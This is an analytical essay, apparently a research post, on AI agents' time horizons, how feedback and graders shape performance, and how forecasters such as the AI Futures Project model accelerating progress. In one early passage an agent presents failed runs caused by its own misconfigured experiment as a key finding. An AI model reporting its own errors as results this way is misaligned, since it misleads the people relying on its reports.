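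Hong found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In one example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs never returned an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The experiment had run as instructed, so no error message revealed the mistake, but the agent could have found it by asking why so many answers were missing. Agents in ToolMaze had similar trouble with tools that silently returned wrong results.

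Missing feedback would also help explain why agents rely on their first attempts. In programming, a failed test prompts the agent to try again. A draft research plan looks finished once every section has text, so the agent has to decide for itself that the draft isn't good enough. Models seem to be poor judges of this. In Epoch's test, they preferred their own output to better human work. The Russian news report *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026) describes an experiment in which models overrated solutions from systems at least as capable as themselves. An agent with this bias will approve drafts that it should revise, and developers who use such a model as a grader may train the same bias into the next model.

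The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even when given many examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer made a simple one. But Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but they are 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. If the same skills determined both results, the two models should have been closer. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model also gained 17 points from one version to the next, while OpenAI's gained none. Some aspect of training appears to matter a lot for this kind of work and much less for benchmark scores.

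### Horizons in other domains

In July 2025 METR applied its method to benchmarks from other fields. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons also grew exponentially in other fields.

This comparison is limited evidence about feedback, because METR changed the subject of the work but mostly kept the automatic grading. Software can check answers to mathematics problems and results on most computer-use benchmarks. Similar horizons in mathematics and software could mean that general skills carry over between fields, or that developers trained hard on both. The short horizons in computer use came at least partly from poor perception, which has little to do with judgment.

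Computer use has improved since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking roughly 75 minutes. These scores can't be converted to time horizons, because horizons are based on how long tasks take humans and these times are how long the agents ran. If the old gap between software and computer-use horizons still held, a software horizon of 27 hours would correspond to a computer-use horizon of 16 to 40 minutes.

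Models improve unevenly even across fields with good graders. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index, but 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

In real work, a task's length is sometimes a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs for it, but OpenAI found no correlation between the price and a model's success rate. Possibly these jobs are hard for models because of something other than the amount of work, such as an unclear request.

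The recent speed-up in AI progress may be limited to work that software can grade. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems in which models have no external tools, but that test had only about a year of earlier data, too little to rule out a change.

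### Delegated work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do on tasks their own employees assign. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take a human two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two to three hours, whereas METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

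*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. Naam, an author and investor, used models' scores on Epoch's index to estimate their horizons on METR's scale. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal puts the real-work horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

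Much of the gap at 50% could come from differences in how well the people being timed know the work. On METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. OpenAI's figure of two to four hours presumably refers to researchers who know their projects. A task that takes one of them three hours might take an outsider 15 to 54 hours, and METR's figure of 27 hours falls in that range. The agents could therefore be about equally capable in both settings.

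A factor of 33 or 41 is harder to explain this way. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as stated, such as those that need a file the agent can't access. The invented agent introduced at the start has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop to just under four minutes, while its 50% horizon would drop only to 42 minutes. Critics have raised impossible tasks as an objection to Naam's estimates.

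The OpenAI figures suggest that success falls more slowly with length in real work than on METR's tasks. If agents succeed 80% of the time at 16 minutes and 46% at around three hours, the decline takes about three and a half doublings of task length. A similar decline on METR's original tasks took 2 to 2.6 doublings. In real work, agents apparently fail a fair number of short assignments too, but their success rate then drops less with each doubling. Vague requests, impossible tasks and weak judgment would all produce this pattern, because none of them depends much on length.

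The failures also don't consistently coincide with a lack of feedback. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Software can test much of that inference code, so an agent can fail at difficult engineering even when feedback is plentiful.

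### A long run with thousands of tests

Long autonomous runs depend heavily on what people supply, even though they seem like the most direct evidence that agents can do long work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an online discussion of METR's results, the programmer Simon Willison describes having OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, translate an HTML parser (a program that reads the code of web pages) from Python into JavaScript in December 2025. Codex worked for more than four hours and solved what he considered a difficult problem "through sheer brute-force".

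Willison gave the agent a goal, a working program to copy and 9,200 tests. The agent could take the design from the original program and use the tests to find which parts were still wrong. So it needed persistence and skill at repairing errors, but it seldom had to decide what the program should do or whether the work was finished. Passing the tests is strong evidence that the parser behaves correctly, but weaker evidence that other programmers would find the code easy to maintain. Willison also said the hard part had been finding a task that justified such a long run.

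An agent can run for a long time because it is doing a lot of work, because it is slow, or because it keeps failing and trying again. A four-hour run therefore doesn't show that the agent has a four-hour time horizon.

People fill a similar role in longer research work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' skills extend to tasks of this length, but people still set the priorities beforehand and judge which results to pursue afterward.

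Researchers could measure how much the tests contribute by repeating a run like Willison's with all the tests, a tenth of them, and none, then scoring each result on the full set. This would vary the feedback while keeping the task and its length the same.

### Missing skills or weaker ones

Agents may do worse on work without feedback because it also requires skills that short graded tasks don't teach. Choosing what is worth measuring is plausibly one of them. Coding exercises come with a goal, so an agent can practise on thousands of them without having to judge whether the goal is a good one. METR's evaluation-design results and Epoch's finding that models reuse existing ideas both fit this explanation. If it is right, horizons on checkable tasks could keep doubling while agents remain unable to run a research project alone.

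The other explanation is that agents use the same skills but less well. Relying on a first attempt is poor self-checking, and mistaking a faulty setup for a discovery is a failure to notice an error. Agents show both weaknesses on short graded tasks, but tests often catch the resulting errors. In the earlier example, the agent catches 95% of its errors with tests and 50% without them, which alone could make its horizon ten times shorter without tests. If this explanation is right, better self-checking should also help on work with little feedback, even if agents learn it on short tasks.

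The second explanation seems more likely for execution and error-checking. Epoch describes familiar mistakes, and an agent that can write the corrected experiment but doesn't see the need for it already has most of the necessary skills. The first explanation seems more likely for choosing questions and recognising good ideas, since models also do worse than humans at scoring arguments, which doesn't require carrying out a long plan. The improvement in evaluation design over the past year is compatible with both explanations, because developers may have trained on such tasks directly.

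Expert review could help show whether an agent lacks only feedback or something more. Researchers could let an agent finish a research plan, have an expert say only that it contains a serious flaw, and let the agent try again. If the second version is good, the agent had the skill to improve the plan and only needed to be told it was flawed. If the agent changes the wrong things, or can't find the flaw even when the expert names the section, it lacks more than feedback.

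Either way, transfer might make each doubling easier on tasks with good feedback but bring smaller or later gains in other work. According to Faisal, Naam finds that the gap between real work and the horizons in the AI 2027 scenario has roughly tripled since June. Part of that increase comes from the scenario's steep curve, and a few months of data from two companies can't establish a trend. But real work so far shows no sign of the rapid acceleration the scenario assumed.

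### What deployment data can't separate

Records of agents at work don't hold the tasks constant. OpenAI's September post notes that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work as well as seeing them succeed more often. Such a shift can hide progress completely. In this invented example, an agent improves at both routine and hard tasks of the same length, but employees begin to delegate more of the hard ones:

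| | Routine tasks | Success on routine tasks | Hard tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 80 | 60% | 20 | 10% | 50% |
| October | 40 | 70% | 60 | 20% | 40% |

The success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agent if employees learn which tasks agents tend to fail and stop delegating them. With practice, people also write clearer instructions, add tests and step in when they see an agent going wrong. A longer unattended run may reflect a better agent, a more trusting user or a larger budget. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up coding-agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day, which shows how much they use the agents but not how much the agents can do without help.

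Like benchmark scores and transcripts, these records also can't show whether an agent learned its skills on short tasks or long ones.

Random assignment removes some of these problems. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task, so a change in what people delegate can't explain the difference.

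But a script's running time gives quick, clear feedback, which much long work lacks, and the participants could use their own judgment whenever the model's fell short. A similar study would reveal more if the task were something like designing an evaluation, some agents worked alone, and experts graded the results without knowing who or what had produced them.

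## How forecasting models use the claim

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use the idea of easier doublings in their models of when AI will automate coding at the leading AI company. In these models, the doubling difficulty factor, d, sets how quickly growth in time horizons accelerates, and a small change in d can move the forecast date by years.

### From d to a date

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

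T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

months. (If d is exactly 1, the total is simply T × n.) When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds T / (1 − d). The table gives the months needed when the first doubling takes four:

| d | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 24 | 64 | 229 | no limit |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 80 | no limit |
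| 0.95 | 18 | 32 | 51 | 80 |
| 0.92 | 17 | 28 | 41 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 26 | 35 | 40 |

Ten doublings take a horizon from one hour to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before (d = 0.9), AI reaches 1,000 hours 14 months sooner than if every doubling takes the same time (d = 1), and 14 months after that it can do tasks of any length.

After five doublings, the curves for 0.95 and 0.92 are only about a month apart, but their end points are 30 months apart.

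Lifland and Jurkovic used this arithmetic in April 2025 to forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In simulations with superexponential growth, they set d at 0.9. They also gave a 10% probability to slowing growth, with d set at 1.1.

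They disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was 10 years. With 2,000 hours in a working year, their settings imply these times:

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if d = 1 | Time if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

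Acceleration roughly halves the time to a ten-year horizon. It also narrows the gap between the two requirements from 28 months at a d of 1 to 8 months at 0.9, so the disagreement matters much less. Lifland and Jurkovic then shortened the times to allow for AI speeding up AI research, and added some months for making the coder fast and cheap.

### Effort measured in effective compute

The AI Futures Project's later model measures effort in effective compute instead of months. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, Eli Lifland defines d in orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) of effective compute. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes half an order of magnitude, effective compute has to grow 3.2-fold. With a d of 0.92, each doubling takes 0.92 times as many orders of magnitude as the one before, so the second takes 0.46,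 or 2.9-fold growth, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 6.25 orders of magnitude.

The date then depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, the first doubling of the horizon takes four months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. At half that growth rate and the same d, it becomes infinite after 100 months.

A d below 1 is also much easier to reach on this logarithmic scale than on a linear one. Suppose a one-hour horizon takes a total of 1,000 units of effective compute, a two-hour horizon 2,000 and a four-hour horizon 4,000. The first doubling adds 1,000 units and the second adds 2,000, so d is 2 when measured in units. But total compute doubles each time, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude, so d is 1 on the forecasters' scale. If d were 0.92 on that scale, the second doubling would add about 1,780 units and the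 third about 3,020. Each doubling would still take more compute than the last, but horizons would grow superexponentially as long as effective compute kept growing exponentially.

The high values of d in experiments therefore don't contradict the project's forecasts. In Salimans and Chen's cliff-walk problem, training time grew with the square of the length, so each doubling of length multiplied training time by four. This gives a d of 4 in plain units, but a d of 1 on the forecasters' scale, because each doubling added the same number of orders of magnitude. An experiment would support the forecasts only if each doubling multiplied total training by a smaller factor than the previous doubling did.

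### The judgements behind the value

In April 2025, Lifland put the probability of superexponential growth at 45% and Jurkovic put it at 40%. By December, Lifland thought his figure should have been higher, even though the project's new model predicted a later date for full coding automation than the old one had. He relied on the similarity of long-task skills and on the argument that an AI much more capable than humans would have an infinite time horizon.

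The infinite-horizon argument depends on how the project defines success. An AI must finish a task as quickly as a human would, with a proportionate share of computing power, so it gets more time and computing power for longer tasks. Lifland considers human programmers sped up 100 times, who could try a task 100 times in the period that one ordinary programmer needs. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and they could recognise a success, they would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An AI like this might keep its success rate above 80% however long the task was. Lifland thinks it less likely, but possible, that the rate would drop below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would make the AI's horizon huge but finite.

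Since this argument doesn't depend on transfer, the project's value of d is not an estimate of transfer alone.

To choose the value, Lifland estimated how hard some stretches of horizon growth would be, before he saw what his estimates implied for d. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied a d of about 0.93. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 0.7. The table converts these into effort, with 40 hours in a working week and 50 weeks in a year:

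| Growth in horizon | Effort by Lifland's estimates | Effort if d is always 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 hours | 100 | 100 |
| 1 to 4 weeks | 68 | 64 |
| 1 to 4 years | 9 | 40 |

The project kept d constant, even though the two columns differ widely for the longest tasks, because it found no better curve that was about as simple. It chose a median of 0.92 for d because 0.7 fit past data poorly and looked too aggressive compared with other trends.

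Lifland calls his estimates weak evidence, but substantial compared with the other evidence available. The value of d is not based on any experiment on transfer. A reader who thinks that going from a one-year project to a four-year project is nearly as big a step as going from a one-hour task to a four-hour task would choose a d close to 1.

### titotal's critique and the replies

titotal's critique of June 2025 made three main objections to the April model. One was that its authors had given thin reasons for a curve with extreme consequences. They had fixed d at 0.9 in every superexponential simulation, with no uncertainty, and hadn't explained why they chose that number.

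The project had also mistakenly cited the fact that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them as a reason to expect acceleration. If older models were released after a longer delay, they were finished earlier than their release dates suggest, so the same progress took more time and growth was slower than it looked. The project withdrew that argument and conceded that its case had been underdeveloped, but it still thinks superexponential growth deserves substantial weight.

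The second objection was that the model fit past data poorly. titotal ran it backwards from 2025 and found that its median superexponential curve missed METR's earlier measurements. According to the AI Futures Project, most of the mismatch came from a programming error in how the model handled AI's contribution to research. The forecasters assumed that AI's help made progress about 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between those points, the code used a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. When run backwards, the code gave values below 1, which would mean that earlier AI tools had slowed research down.

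With the error fixed, the superexponential curve fits the past much better and the exponential curve fits worse. The project admits this was luck, since it hadn't tested the fit before publishing. The fix alone moved the median date by about nine months. Combined with some of the project's own corrections and others prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, it moved Lifland's median in the time horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029.

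A better fit to the data is also only modest evidence for a curve. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. The curves nearly matched over the years measured, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The third objection was that the starting horizon barely mattered. The time until the horizon becomes infinite is T / (1 − d), which doesn't include the starting horizon, so with the April settings it is 45 months for any starting value. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. On the superexponential curve, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes and only one more month to reach an infinite horizon.

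The project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes and d is 0.9, the four doublings before it took 5.0, 5.6, 6.2 and 6.9 months. An AI with a starting horizon of about one minute therefore needs 24 months to reach 15 minutes, and another 45 months for its horizon to become infinite.

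This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on the current doubling time, which is hard to estimate from a few recent models. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. With a d of 0.92, Kokotajlo's change alone lowers the limit from 69 months to 50.

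### Forecasts and outcomes

GPT-5 was an early test of the superexponential forecast in AI 2027. tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* in August that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. A commenter called this strong evidence against the forecast, because the line on an AI 2027 chart reached four hours by the end of 2025.

Lifland had already confirmed to titotal that AI 2027's published curve was a rough sketch and did not come from the simulations. The April settings, starting in March 2025 and without any speed-up from AI research, give a time horizon of about 33 minutes for August whether d is 1 or 0.9, since barely one doubling had passed. GPT-5 was somewhat behind both curves, which is slight evidence against the assumed pace but no evidence about d.

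Ajeya Cotra's forecast, by contrast, seemed too low at first. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra's post that month, called the January forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure for the best public models was 27 hours, close to the original median. A single noisy result had made a reasonable forecast look badly wrong, although the November figure doesn't fully confirm the forecast because METR had changed its tasks in between.

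AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later raised to 75%. Most other forecasters underestimated progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

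The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. He had assumed a shorter doubling time and, after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do, cut the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would require from three years to one.

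In August the project stopped using time horizons as its main guide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this was because it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and because people disagree so strongly about superexponential growth that they can reach very different forecasts. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a simple version of the forecast, the part of the uplift above 1 has a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

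The choice of d matters much less with this method, though the forecasters expect uplift to accelerate somewhat too. Their overall medians for an Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

The largest change came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even their most aggressive model, published less than three months earlier, had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%.

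This was a large error, but it concerned how much AI helps with research. None of the simple extrapolations behind the new date uses time horizons, so a reader could accept the date and still believe that each doubling of the time horizon takes as much effective compute as the last.

The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that computing power for experiments is a likely driver of Anthropic's acceleration. More experiments would let researchers find improvements faster even if AI did no more of the work and skills transferred no better from short tasks to long ones.

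### What dates can't show about transfer

Because doubling times also depend on how fast developers add effort, a forecaster can predict the dates correctly with the wrong value of d. Doublings of 4, 3.6 and 3.24 months fit a d of 0.9 with effort added at a steady rate, but they also fit a d of 1 with effort added 11% faster each time. If d is 0.9 but the growth of effective compute slows by 10% with each doubling, every doubling takes four months, and a sceptic who predicted plain exponential growth will appear to have been right.

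Whether a forecast looks right can also depend on the choice of tasks. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. The author had expected it to be four times as long. The gap between the two factors is 2.3 doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, a forecast that is on time for one set of tasks could be nine months late for the other.

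Forecasters could make d easier to test by predicting how much effective compute each of the next few doublings will take, as well as when each will happen. A developer that knows its own compute could then check the prediction even if spending had changed.
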